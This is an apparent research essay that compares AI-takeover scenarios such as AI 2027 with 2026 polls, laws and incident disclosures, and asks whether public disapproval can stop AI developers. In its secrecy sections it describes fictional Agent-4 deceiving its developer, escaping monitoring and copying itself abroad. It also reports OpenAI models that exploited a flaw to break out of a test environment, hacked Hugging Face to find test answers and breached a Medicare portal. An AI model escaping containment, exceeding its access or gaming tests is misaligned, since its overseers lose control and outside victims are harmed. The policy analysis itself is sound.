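*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) describes a future in which no AI needs to seize power. By 2027, researchers know how to train a model so that they can change its goals later, and AI spreads through the economy without a sudden jump to superintelligence. This isn't strictly a takeover scenario, but by the end humans don't understand their world well or have much influence over where power goes.

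In L Rudolf L's scenario, the public gets used to AI quickly. When AI starts writing most software in 2026, many consumers are amazed and disoriented for a few weeks, then treat it as normal. By the end of the year, most people assume that AI can do practically anything digital and are surprised to hear of something it can't do. In later years they come to trust the AIs they use because they find them nearly always right, while established media slowly lose ground. One reader suggested that whoever controlled the AIs would use them to push a political agenda and that the public would eventually notice. L Rudolf L replied that people will sometimes notice but keep relying on AI anyway, much as they rely on Wikipedia despite its biases, because most have no better source.

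The harm in this story is also easy to miss. Employers find it much easier to stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts than to fire the ones they have, so the first people to lose out are those who never get the job, and they have no employer to picket. Established lawyers do better, and many countries have laws that forbid replacing them with AI. These laws restrict the use of AI in one profession and probably don't slow the companies that build it, but a small, organized group with a specific demand achieves more in this story than the 10,000 people who march on Washington in *AI 2027*.

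In both scenarios, governments mostly react to disasters. In one scenario, tests show by 2027 that the best models, including some that anyone can download, could help someone engineer a pandemic, but governments don't care enough to do much without a major incident. In the AI Futures Project's story, Congress passes a bill only after four people die. Both scenarios seem to assume that warnings alone won't get a legislature to act.

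When readers asked what would protect ordinary people in such a world, L Rudolf L pointed to how leaders see themselves. American leaders think of themselves as freedom-loving, and Chinese leaders as heirs to a civilization that must continue. In the story, the Chinese Communist Party commits to the perpetual existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. He compared this to British opposition to slavery in the 1700s, which, on his reading of the historian Christopher Brown, grew more from Britons' view of themselves as a uniquely liberal people than from arguments about the welfare of slaves. He also expects American politicians to stop AI companies from supplanting them, because politicians are good at spotting threats to their own power. If he is right, developers could face firm limits that have almost nothing to do with public disapproval.

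A commenter on *A Medium Scenario*, a story on the forum LessWrong, objects that it assumes AI-made entertainment so addictive that practically everyone gives up everything else. The commenter thinks many people would use their new time and money to have children instead.

### Distrust as a reason to look away

*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, is about European decline, not AI takeover. It opens in March 2031 with Caroline Dubois, a fictional French official at the European Commission, trying to steady herself in a Washington bathroom while a handful of people down the corridor decide Europe's future. It then goes back to 2025 to explain how this happened.

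Caroline's colleagues in Brussels distrust American AI companies, and the main effect is that they don't believe what the companies say. A thoughtful senior official doubts that AI needs vast datacenters because Sam Altman, Larry Ellison and Donald Trump said on stage that it does. When GPT-5 turns out to be less impressive than OpenAI had suggested, the skeptics feel vindicated. When Caroline tells her unit that programmers in San Francisco now have AI write nearly all their code and that the companies are using it to build their next models, someone asks whether she has peer-reviewed studies. Her colleagues can't easily check for themselves, because Commission rules effectively ban them from using Claude or ChatGPT on their work devices.

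Caroline's colleagues are officials, not voters, but the public could react the same way. These officials dislike AI companies so much that they dismiss talk of powerful AI as salesmanship, and so see no reason to regulate it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Americans eventually believe that OpenBrain's model is dangerous and want something done. Both groups would give much the same answer if a poll asked whether they trusted AI companies.

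### How common is the ineffective public?

| Story | What the public does | What changes | A telling phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, in SuperSummary and AI in Context | Never finds out | Nothing; the plague ends resistance to automation | "that would earn Sable more attention than it wants" |
| U3, in Clymer | Absent from the abstract | Nothing | "largely ignored due to intense geopolitical and commercial competition" (abstract) |
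| Rival AIs, in the AI Futures Project: Americans | Protest, with some success | A law, safety money, Agent-4's shutdown | "Deployment of powerful AI models serves to “wake up” society" |
| Rival AIs, in the AI Futures Project: other countries | Some leaders side with the AI; many citizens are uneasy | Agent-4 gains hosts and weapons | "they should trust the US even less" |
| *A History of the Future*, by L Rudolf L | Comes to trust AI | Little; lawyers keep their protection | "almost always correct and superhumanly helpful every day" |
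| *Europe 2031*, by Juijn and colleagues | Officials distrust the companies and dismiss their claims | Little | "six people are deciding the fate of the European continent" |

Among the scenarios covered here, only the race ending of *AI 2027* portrays a public that knows what is going on, broadly objects, and gets almost nothing for it, so this is not a pattern across the genre. Among the takeover stories, only *AI 2027* and its follow-up clearly show people turning against AI companies. In the follow-up, public anger accomplishes a good deal, so Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on both, don't seem to think that protest has to fail.

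The stories do share a weaker feature, which is that public opinion never decides whether anyone builds superintelligence. But a story in which voters stop the company wouldn't be a takeover scenario. If ten forecasters each gave the public a 40 percent chance of stopping the developers, and each then wrote out how a takeover might happen, the public would fail in all ten stories, and a reader couldn't infer the 40 percent by counting them. The writers also talk to each other. Juijn, for example, gave feedback on the AI Futures Project's follow-up before *Europe 2031* appeared, so two scenarios that agree aren't quite two independent opinions.

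The timing may be more informative, because the public achieves a real success in the follow-up and it still comes too late. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers copy it in early October 2027, and the whistleblower's memo reaches the newspapers on October 10. A second copy is already running in China by the time Americans learn that there is a system to shut down.

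## The public finds out too late

By the time the October leak reaches the newspapers in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has kept its best models from the public for nine months. Disapproval can fail as a constraint here because people can't object to a system they have never heard of. The AI Futures Project describes a series of decisions, most of them defensible on their own, rather than a cover-up. Together, those decisions leave nearly everyone outside the company and the executive branch ignorant of what OpenBrain has built.

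### How OpenBrain keeps its models to itself

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Its safety team has found that the model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, so holding it back looks responsible. The company also has selfish reasons to wait. It wants Agent-2 for its own research, and further training is still improving the model a lot, so there is no hurry to turn it into a product. Companies often release a model a few months after an internal result anyway, so some secrecy happens without anyone deciding on it.

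Only about 250 people have full knowledge of Agent-2. A footnote by the AI Futures Project lists 200 at OpenBrain, including 140 who work on capabilities and only 10 who work on alignment, and 50 officials from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the federal cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute. Nobody on the list works for Congress, a court, a state government or a newspaper. China has several spies in the project, so its government learns about Agent-2 before most senators do.

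In May, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense starts to require security clearances for anyone who works on the models. OpenBrain fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, or removes their access, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Losing them does OpenBrain little harm, because AI now does most of the research.

OpenBrain had also promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, before deploying them. But it defined deployment as release to outside customers, so the promise doesn't cover a model that only OpenBrain uses. America's closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access to Agent-3 in August, five months after OpenBrain built it.

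People are behind partly because of secrecy, but academics, politicians and journalists also underestimate AI because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. From July the public can use Agent-3-mini, which is better than OpenBrain's typical employee, but outsiders don't know about Agent-4, which has existed only since September. Even a short period of secrecy matters because Agent-4 makes about four years of algorithmic progress in a month.

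### Eighty-two days

*AI 2027* doesn't give the day of the leak. Its follow-up gives October 10, 82 days before the end of December, when humans probably lose their last chance of keeping control.

In the scenario, Congress sends its subpoenas within the month, which is plausible. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. By late August Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Getting answers can take much longer, especially from an administration that doesn't want to give them. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021.

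A hearing can also come quickly if the witnesses cooperate. An Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on October 6, 2026, less than two weeks after the Prime Minister revealed that the company's agents had breached government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). (Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear.) So Congress could probably have held a hearing on Agent-4 before the end of October. But a hearing only gives legislators information and embarrasses witnesses. It doesn't switch anything off, and Agent-4 would make two years of progress during two weeks of preparation.

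Legislatures usually can't pass a law in the time left after the public finds out. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took nearly nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature in late September. Australia's government, which already wanted AI safety legislation, plans to introduce it in 2027. Congress can act much faster in an emergency, as when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A bill that quick would beat the deadline in *AI 2027* by over a month, so *AI 2027* is too confident when it dismisses Congress as too slow in a footnote. The bill would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

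The next election comes too late for voters to intervene. Americans vote for President and Congress on November 7, 2028, about thirteen months after the leak, and the winners take office in January 2029, a year after the window closes.

If someone had leaked Agent-2's abilities in January 2027 instead, lawmakers working at California's speed would have finished a statute in late September, just as Agent-4 was arriving. By this rough measure, secrecy delays public knowledge by about nine months, long enough to determine whether an ordinary law is possible. But the earlier leak would have been less frightening, because Agent-2 is mostly aligned and nobody has caught it working against the company, so lawmakers might well have taken longer.

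### Two disclosures in 2026

OpenAI had two incidents in 2026 that make it possible to check how long such secrets last.

Around the weekend of July 11, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they found an unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

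Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either. Programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20 and went public the next day. Tom's Hardware put the delay at ten days.

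On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised more details but had not given a date. Its technical report came out on August 26 and showed that the events had begun weeks earlier. An internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and on June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alarm, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, as The Next Web described. Some people at OpenAI therefore had a warning about eight weeks before the public heard that its models were involved.

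The other incident came out much more slowly. Early on June 19, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 it e-mailed a public address for security tips, where government staff found the message a day and a half later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this timeline from e-mails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail, and by then some staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

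| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Weekend of July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| The victim knows of a break-in | By July 16, from its own monitoring | September 11, from OpenAI's e-mail |
| The public knows OpenAI's agents did it | July 21 | Late September |
| From break-in to public knowledge | 10 days | About 14 weeks |

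If Agent-4's misbehavior in September 2027 had come out as quickly as the Hugging Face break-in, the public would have known that month. With a delay like Medicare's, it would have found out in December.

Parts of these cases fit *AI 2027* well. The most capable model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so nobody could have learned its capabilities by using OpenAI's products. The public learned of the break-in after a victim had already noticed the damage. In the Medicare case the victim hadn't noticed, and OpenAI agreed at the Australian hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without its e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The delays in the table probably understate how long incidents generally stay secret, because the table includes only incidents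 that came out. OpenAI is now reviewing its tests back to November 2025 for other incidents.

The single leak in *AI 2027* fits much less well, because in 2026 people found out through a series of disclosures, mostly without whistleblowers. Hugging Face spoke first, then OpenAI, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations around the world. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, examined the behavior of OpenAI's agents and published their findings on the same day as its technical report. They saw more than OpenBrain lets outsiders see, but only after the damage and at OpenAI's invitation. *AI 2027* has no comparable series of incidents before October 2027. A public that had lived through one would probably find a leaked memo about Agent-4 easier to believe.

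The reasons for the delays differ too. The July delay was mostly due to ignorance, since OpenAI announced its part within a day of working it out. The Medicare case looks more like OpenBrain, because OpenAI knew for 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Kwon apologized at the hearing and said the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

Outsiders who hear about a break-in learn that a stronger model exists and what it did on one occasion, but not how much it speeds up its developer's research, which is the most important fact about Agent-2 and Agent-4. A company could report every incident promptly and still keep the speedup secret.

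### What companies have to report

SB 53 is the first US law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute's text, reproduced by CounselStack, requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis.

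SB 53 weakens the assumption of secrecy in *AI 2027*, which came out before the bill became law. If OpenBrain assessed the risks of using Agent-2 internally in January 2027, officials in Sacramento should have a summary by the spring, and none of them is among the 250 people who are supposed to know. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain stays on good terms with the White House partly because the federal government could override state laws.

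The public would still see very little. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal-use reports, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to a digest of *SB 53*. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated incidents. If OpenBrain reported Agent-4 in September 2027, the public could expect to see it as an unnamed incident in the summary due in January 2028, just after the last month when the information might have made a difference.

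OpenBrain might not have to report Agent-4. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the reportable incidents, which include loss of control that causes death or injury and harm from a catastrophic risk. The closest to Agent-4's case is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agent-4 does this, but in September the evidence is circumstantial, and a company that wanted to keep going could say it hadn't discovered an incident yet.

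The Hugging Face break-in might count, because OpenAI's agents evaded automated security checks during a test of hacking, not of deception. The Medicare breach almost certainly wouldn't, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patient records. The 15-day deadline also runs from discovery. Even if the breach had counted, the deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its e-mail, but not the nearly eight weeks before it noticed the breach.

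In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which regulates such models. But this duty begins only when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says it never did so with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenBrain's definition of deployment leaves the same gap in the company's promise. Australia is considering mandatory incident reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would support. Whether such a rule would work against a company like OpenBrain depends on whether it covers models that are not on the market.

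Whistleblower law has a similar weakness. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risks of critical safety incidents if they report serious concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't protect someone who gives a memo to a newspaper, as OpenBrain's whistleblower does. It may also do little for employees whom OpenBrain sidelines through security clearances, since the company can say government rules left it no choice. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect people who go straight to the press about an imminent danger to the public, and the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. But if the Act's duties don't cover an unreleased model, there may be no breach to report.

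### If the same year took five

Whether the public finds out too late depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from matching researchers to surpassing everyone. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain's models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything during 2027. That pace is roughly the AI Futures Project's median guess, and the group thinks takeoff could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

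Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that real progress has run at 65 to 75 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 82 days would become 109 to 126, still too few for a law on California's timetable.

At a fifth of the speed, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031. The window would be 410 days, long enough for a moderately long subpoena fight, several hearings and a statute that takes nine months. California's quarterly summaries and yearly reports would also start to matter, because five yearly reports would appear before the story ended instead of one.

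Elections would help less than one might expect. If the timeline is taken literally, the November 2028 presidential election would correspond to mid-May in the story, when OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 and is removing possible whistleblowers. The leak would come on about November 11, 2030, six days after the midterm elections, and the window would close before the next elections. Still, midterm voters would have known for about a year that OpenBrain claimed to have AGI, and many would be worried about their jobs. They could elect a Congress hostile to the company without having heard of Agent-4.

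The secret would also be harder to keep. OpenBrain would have to hide each model for years while staff left for other jobs and rivals caught up. If rivals stayed three to nine months behind, they would be selling something close to OpenBrain's best model long before anyone leaked a memo about it. If their lag lengthened with the rest of the timeline, to between one and four years, OpenBrain could still hide its lead.

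A takeoff five times faster would shrink the 82 days to about 16, and California gives a company 15 days to file its confidential report.

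## Disapproval that is broad but not a priority

For public disapproval to constrain developers, people who learn about a dangerous model in time still have to care about it more than prices, crime or the state of the government. In *AI 2027* most Americans don't, even after the leak. Similarly, in American polls from late 2025 to the autumn of 2026, large majorities worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but hardly anyone calls it the country's biggest problem.

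### Disliking AI

Someone can dislike AI, want the companies to police themselves, support a new law, and still vote based on grocery prices. Readers can easily mistake a poll about one of these attitudes for a poll about another.

Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a poll of 1,001 registered voters taken on April 17–20, 2026. In the poll, 43 percent had a favorable opinion of AI and 54 percent an unfavorable one. More voters thought AI hurts than helps privacy (63 percent to 13) and job creation (56 to 21). But when asked about their own lives, only 30 percent said AI hurts, while 26 percent said it helps and 43 percent said it makes no difference. So at least 24 percent of voters dislike AI without thinking that it harms them personally. They may be worried about other people or about the future, and either worry is easy to put off until after the next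 election.

The dislike has grown slowly. *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025), published on the left-wing site Daily Kos, reports a Pew study in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 13 points since 2021, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Using AI doesn't seem to remove the worry. Most millennials and most of Generation Z use AI tools often, and most of each group think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. This fits *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3-mini sells very well while its maker becomes less popular.

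Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters from February 28 to March 2, 2026, found that 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, while 47 percent were not very or not at all concerned.

Trust in the companies is harder to measure, because none of these polls asked people to rate an individual AI developer, as the fictional pollsters in *AI 2027* do with OpenBrain. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted December 12–15, 2025, that asked who should oversee the technology. The tech industry itself was chosen by 28 percent, state governments by 26 percent, Congress by 24 percent and the president by 11 percent, while about a tenth wanted no regulation at all. The 28 percent need not reflect trust, since a voter who blames the companies might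 still want them to fix the problems they caused. But in *AI 2027* the President is basically the only person who can stop OpenBrain, and only about one in nine of the voters polled wanted the president to oversee AI.

Support for AI rules is much broader than dislike of AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May 15–18 poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 77 percent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked to choose a priority for the rules, 80 percent chose protecting the public and 19 percent chose promoting innovation. Only 54 percent had an unfavorable opinion of AI a month earlier, so many people who don't dislike AI must also want rules for it.

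### Ranking it

Gallup (2026) asked Americans its usual question on July 1–19: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 26 percent named the government, 17 percent the cost of living, and 1 percent the advancement of computers and technology. AI has no separate category. A trucker who expects a self-driving truck to replace him might answer "jobs", so the 1 percent probably understates how many people have AI on their minds. But the understatement would have to be huge for the true figure to be near 20 percent.

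Voters rate AI higher when they don't have to choose between it and other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on October 8, 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections. But Pew let them give that rating to as many of the 16 issues as they liked, and the percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave it to about eight. AI came eleventh, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, which 84 percent called very important.

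Voters on the right are the most afraid that AI will take control of humans, but they give AI less weight when they vote. In the Fox News poll of early March, 63 percent of very conservative voters and 58 percent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control. But only 34 percent of voters who preferred Republican candidates told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 54 percent of those who preferred Democrats. Democrats may be thinking more about jobs, the environment or Donald Trump.

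If incidents alone could raise these numbers, events in 2026 should have done so. The technology figure was still only 1 percent in Gallup's September poll, more than a month after Americans learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The answers to Gallup's question can change quickly, though. Almost nobody named terrorism before September 11, 2001, and 46 percent did a month later. The share naming the coronavirus rose from 13 percent in March 2020 to 45 percent in April. A jump to 20 percent within weeks of a leak is therefore possible. But thousands of people had died in the first case, and most of the country was under stay-at-home orders in the second. In *AI 2027* the public reads a memo about a model that hasn't yet visibly hurt anyone. The best reason in *AI 2027* to expect a jump is probably that by then AI does a quarter of the remote work that people did in 2024,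 so the memo reaches readers who already have a grievance.

### Agreement about speed, disagreement about remedies

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people "can't agree on an exact complaint" after the vote to slow down, and their demands range from a complete shutdown to a faster race.

Real Americans are much less evenly divided over the speed of AI development than this suggests. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC from shortly before the November 2026 midterms. In that poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that presented rapid development as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, only two in ten voters chose it.

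The agreement weakens when the question turns to remedies. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted it to limit harm to the environment. These goals are compatible but call for different laws. Keeping a model like Agent-4 under control might require inspectors inside the company, while protecting workers might mean wage insurance or a tax on automation, and an environmental law would mostly affect power plants. A government can therefore act on one goal and neglect the others. In *AI 2027*, the White House does this in August 2027, when it responds to public anger with job training and keeps racing.

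Suppose that 60 voters in 100 disapprove of an AI company. Of these, 20 mainly want to protect jobs, 15 want a basic income, 15 want a complete shutdown, and 10 want the company to publish its models so that nobody monopolizes them. A bill to shut the company down would have 15 committed supporters. The 35 concerned with jobs or income might support it or might accept generous payments instead, and the 10 who want open models may oppose it because it would take away the models they hope to share.

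Protesters can be just as divided. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a demonstration against OpenAI where one man was troubled by military uses of AI, because killing is easier when you can't see the victim. A software engineer there was more worried about the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic, a rival AI company, and thought OpenAI was complicit in it. Ending the retaliation could satisfy the engineer without addressing the other man's concern.

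Voters don't have an obvious party to choose either. When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51 percent said the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, which is within the margin of error. Few people told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Given these numbers, the 2028 campaign in *AI 2027*, where every candidate promises roughly the same mixture of safety and victory over China, seems plausible.

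An international pause is the one specific step that most Americans in *AI 2027* support, but winning that support might be harder than the story implies. In May 2026 Fox News found that 51 percent of voters favored coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent favored acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. A treaty offer from China after a frightening leak could change many minds, and an offer with real concessions is more attractive than coordination in the abstract.

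Datacenter construction is the one AI question on which voters have a clear target. Pew found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building datacenters near them, and only 8 percent like such leaders. Most of the 61 percent dislike them a lot. Even among voters who prefer Republican candidates, 44 percent dislike these leaders, 14 percent like them and 42 percent are indifferent. A datacenter has a specific address and needs a building permit and a local official's approval, so residents who object know which official to contact.

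AI 2027 has no local fights over datacenters, although OpenBrain builds the biggest datacenters in the world and computing power limits how fast its AIs can do research. This is probably a real omission. Many people who oppose a datacenter next door presumably care more about noise, water and electricity bills than about misaligned AI, but a refused permit slows the developer whatever the reason for it. Any single refusal would still have little effect, because OpenBrain's datacenters are spread across the country, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Opponents would have to win in many places at about the same time to slow OpenBrain much.

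### What majorities usually get

The best-known attempt to measure how often public opinion moves policy in the United States is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the population, noted which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

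The views of people with middle incomes predicted policy fairly well on their own, but the effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 45 percent of the changes that four in five affluent people favored, and about 18 percent of those that only one in five favored. People with middle incomes often got what they wanted, but on this reading, that was mostly because richer people wanted it too.

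Critics have disputed the size of this result. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the statistical model badly underestimates the influence of people with middle incomes. Their views are so similar to those of the affluent that the two groups' effects are hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found in the same data that the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent.

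Both sides of this dispute accept that policy changes slowly, no matter who wants the change. In the Gilens and Page data, when 80 percent of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. Public support for AI regulation is also roughly 80 percent. If AI were a typical issue, a well-supported rule would have a somewhat less than even chance of passing within four years. In *AI 2027*, less than three months pass between the leak and the end of human control.

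Differences in opinion by income may also matter. In the Fox News poll of April 2026, 54 percent of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43 percent of all voters. If richer people also want weaker rules, the dispute over Gilens and Page becomes important, because Gilens and Page would expect richer people to get their way, while their critics would expect a more even outcome. But people can like AI and still support rules, and since 80 percent of all voters put protecting the public above innovation, many affluent voters must agree.

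Public attention has a clearer effect. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in every American state and compared it with state law. Law responded strongly to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The match was better on issues that got more public attention. This study is probably more relevant to AI than a study of Congress, since the states have acted first with laws like California's. It also suggests that whether voters would notice a failure to regulate may matter more than the fact that 77 percent of them call regulation urgent.

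Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares fights over the rules for hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters were paying attention, whichever party was in power. They had lobbyists, as well as expertise that politicians and journalists lacked, so they could often shape the rules in working groups that nobody outside the business world followed. Managers found it much harder to get their way on executive pay, which newspapers and voters did follow, because politicians had a reason to oppose them and expertise counted for less.

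AI is constantly in the news in 2026, but the decisions that matter most in *AI 2027* are quiet in Culpepper's sense. Hardly anyone has an opinion about whether a promise to share models before deployment covers internal use, or about an amendment to a Defense Department contract. AI companies can get their way on such questions even if they lose the public argument about AI.

### Whether marching helps

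Protest could make AI a higher priority for the public even without a disaster. Researchers have reasonable evidence that protests can change votes, though most of it comes from movements far larger than the one against AI.

Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places but had nothing to do with their politics, so the researchers could compare dry places with otherwise similar rainy ones. The dry places had bigger rallies, gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterms, and had representatives who voted more conservatively afterwards. However, several hundred thousand people took part that day, and the movement had one party to support.

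Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that counties near nonviolent Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 gave Democratic presidential candidates about two percentage points more of the vote. Violent protests had the opposite effect, and Wasow concluded that the Democrats would probably have won the 1968 election without them.

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed elected Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, varying the details from one politician to the next. The politicians were more likely to care about the issue, move towards the protesters' position and say they would act if the crowd was large and the protesters agreed with each other. How respectable or committed the protesters seemed mattered less. These were stated intentions after a short video, so the effect on real votes could be much weaker. But if the result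 holds, the crowd in *AI 2027* would be at a disadvantage on both size and unity.

The AI Futures Project imagines a protest of 10,000 people in Washington by late 2026, but actual protests have been much smaller. A march past AI company offices in London on February 28, 2026, drew a few hundred people, and MIT Technology Review counted it among the biggest anti-AI protests up to then.

A much larger mobilization took place in Hollywood in 2023, when about 11,500 film and television writers, roughly the size of the Washington crowd in *AI 2027*, went on strike for 148 days over pay, staffing and AI. They won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI and can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work. The writers had specific demands, a single employer group to bargain with, and scripts that the studios needed. Their contract restricts the studios that use AI but does nothing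 to slow the companies that build it. The strike does show that 10,000 people can achieve something when they have work to withhold, as OpenBrain's employees do when they protect their chief executive.

Most people who dislike AI have nothing like that. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People who feel this way may stop thinking of AI as a political problem, and Gallup would then record their worry as something else.

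### The scenario's figures against the record

| Figure in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Nearest real figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 protesters against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | A few hundred in London, February 2026 | Probably too high |
| OpenBrain's net approval of −35 | July 2027 | −11 for AI in general, Fox News, April 2026 | Not yet testable; right direction |
| 20% name AI the most important problem | October 2027 | 1% for all technology, Gallup, September 2026 | Not yet testable; would need a very large jump |
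| Most Americans support talks with China on a pause | November 2027 | 51% favor coordinating regulation with other countries, Fox News, May 2026 | Not yet testable; plausible |

The protest is the only one of these predictions that should already have come true. The forecasters also considered their predictions for the period before 2027 better grounded than the later ones. But by their own measure, AI progress has run at 65 to 75 percent of the pace in their scenario. If public anger follows progress, a protest due in late 2026 would happen between about June and October 2027. Slower progress would be a fair explanation for the delay, but by then it would be a weaker explanation for a small crowd.

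The −35 needs some adjustment before it is compared with a real poll. In the story, 15 percent of people are unsure, while only about 3 percent of voters had no opinion of Fox News. Without the unsure people, OpenBrain's net approval would be about −41, and AI's in April 2026 would still be about −11. The comparison is also between a company and a technology. People may well like a useful product more than the firm that sells it, so a rating of AI in general probably overstates the companies' popularity. Disapproval this strong looks high for 2026 but not for a year in which AI has taken many more jobs.

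The 20 percent figure is the boldest of the three, but it would be less impressive than the story suggests. The slowdown ending puts AI at the top of Gallup's list with 20 percent, which in September 2026 would have placed it second, behind the 26 percent who named the government. For AI to lead with 20 percent, Americans would also have to become less unhappy with their government, which seems unlikely in the month they learn that it let a company build Agent-4 in secret.

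If events moved at 65 to 75 percent of the story's pace, the leak would come between about August 2028 and February 2029. At the early end of that range, Americans would be angriest about AI a few months before a presidential election, when a 20 percent minority would matter much more than in October 2027.

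## Why the people who could stop the developer choose not to

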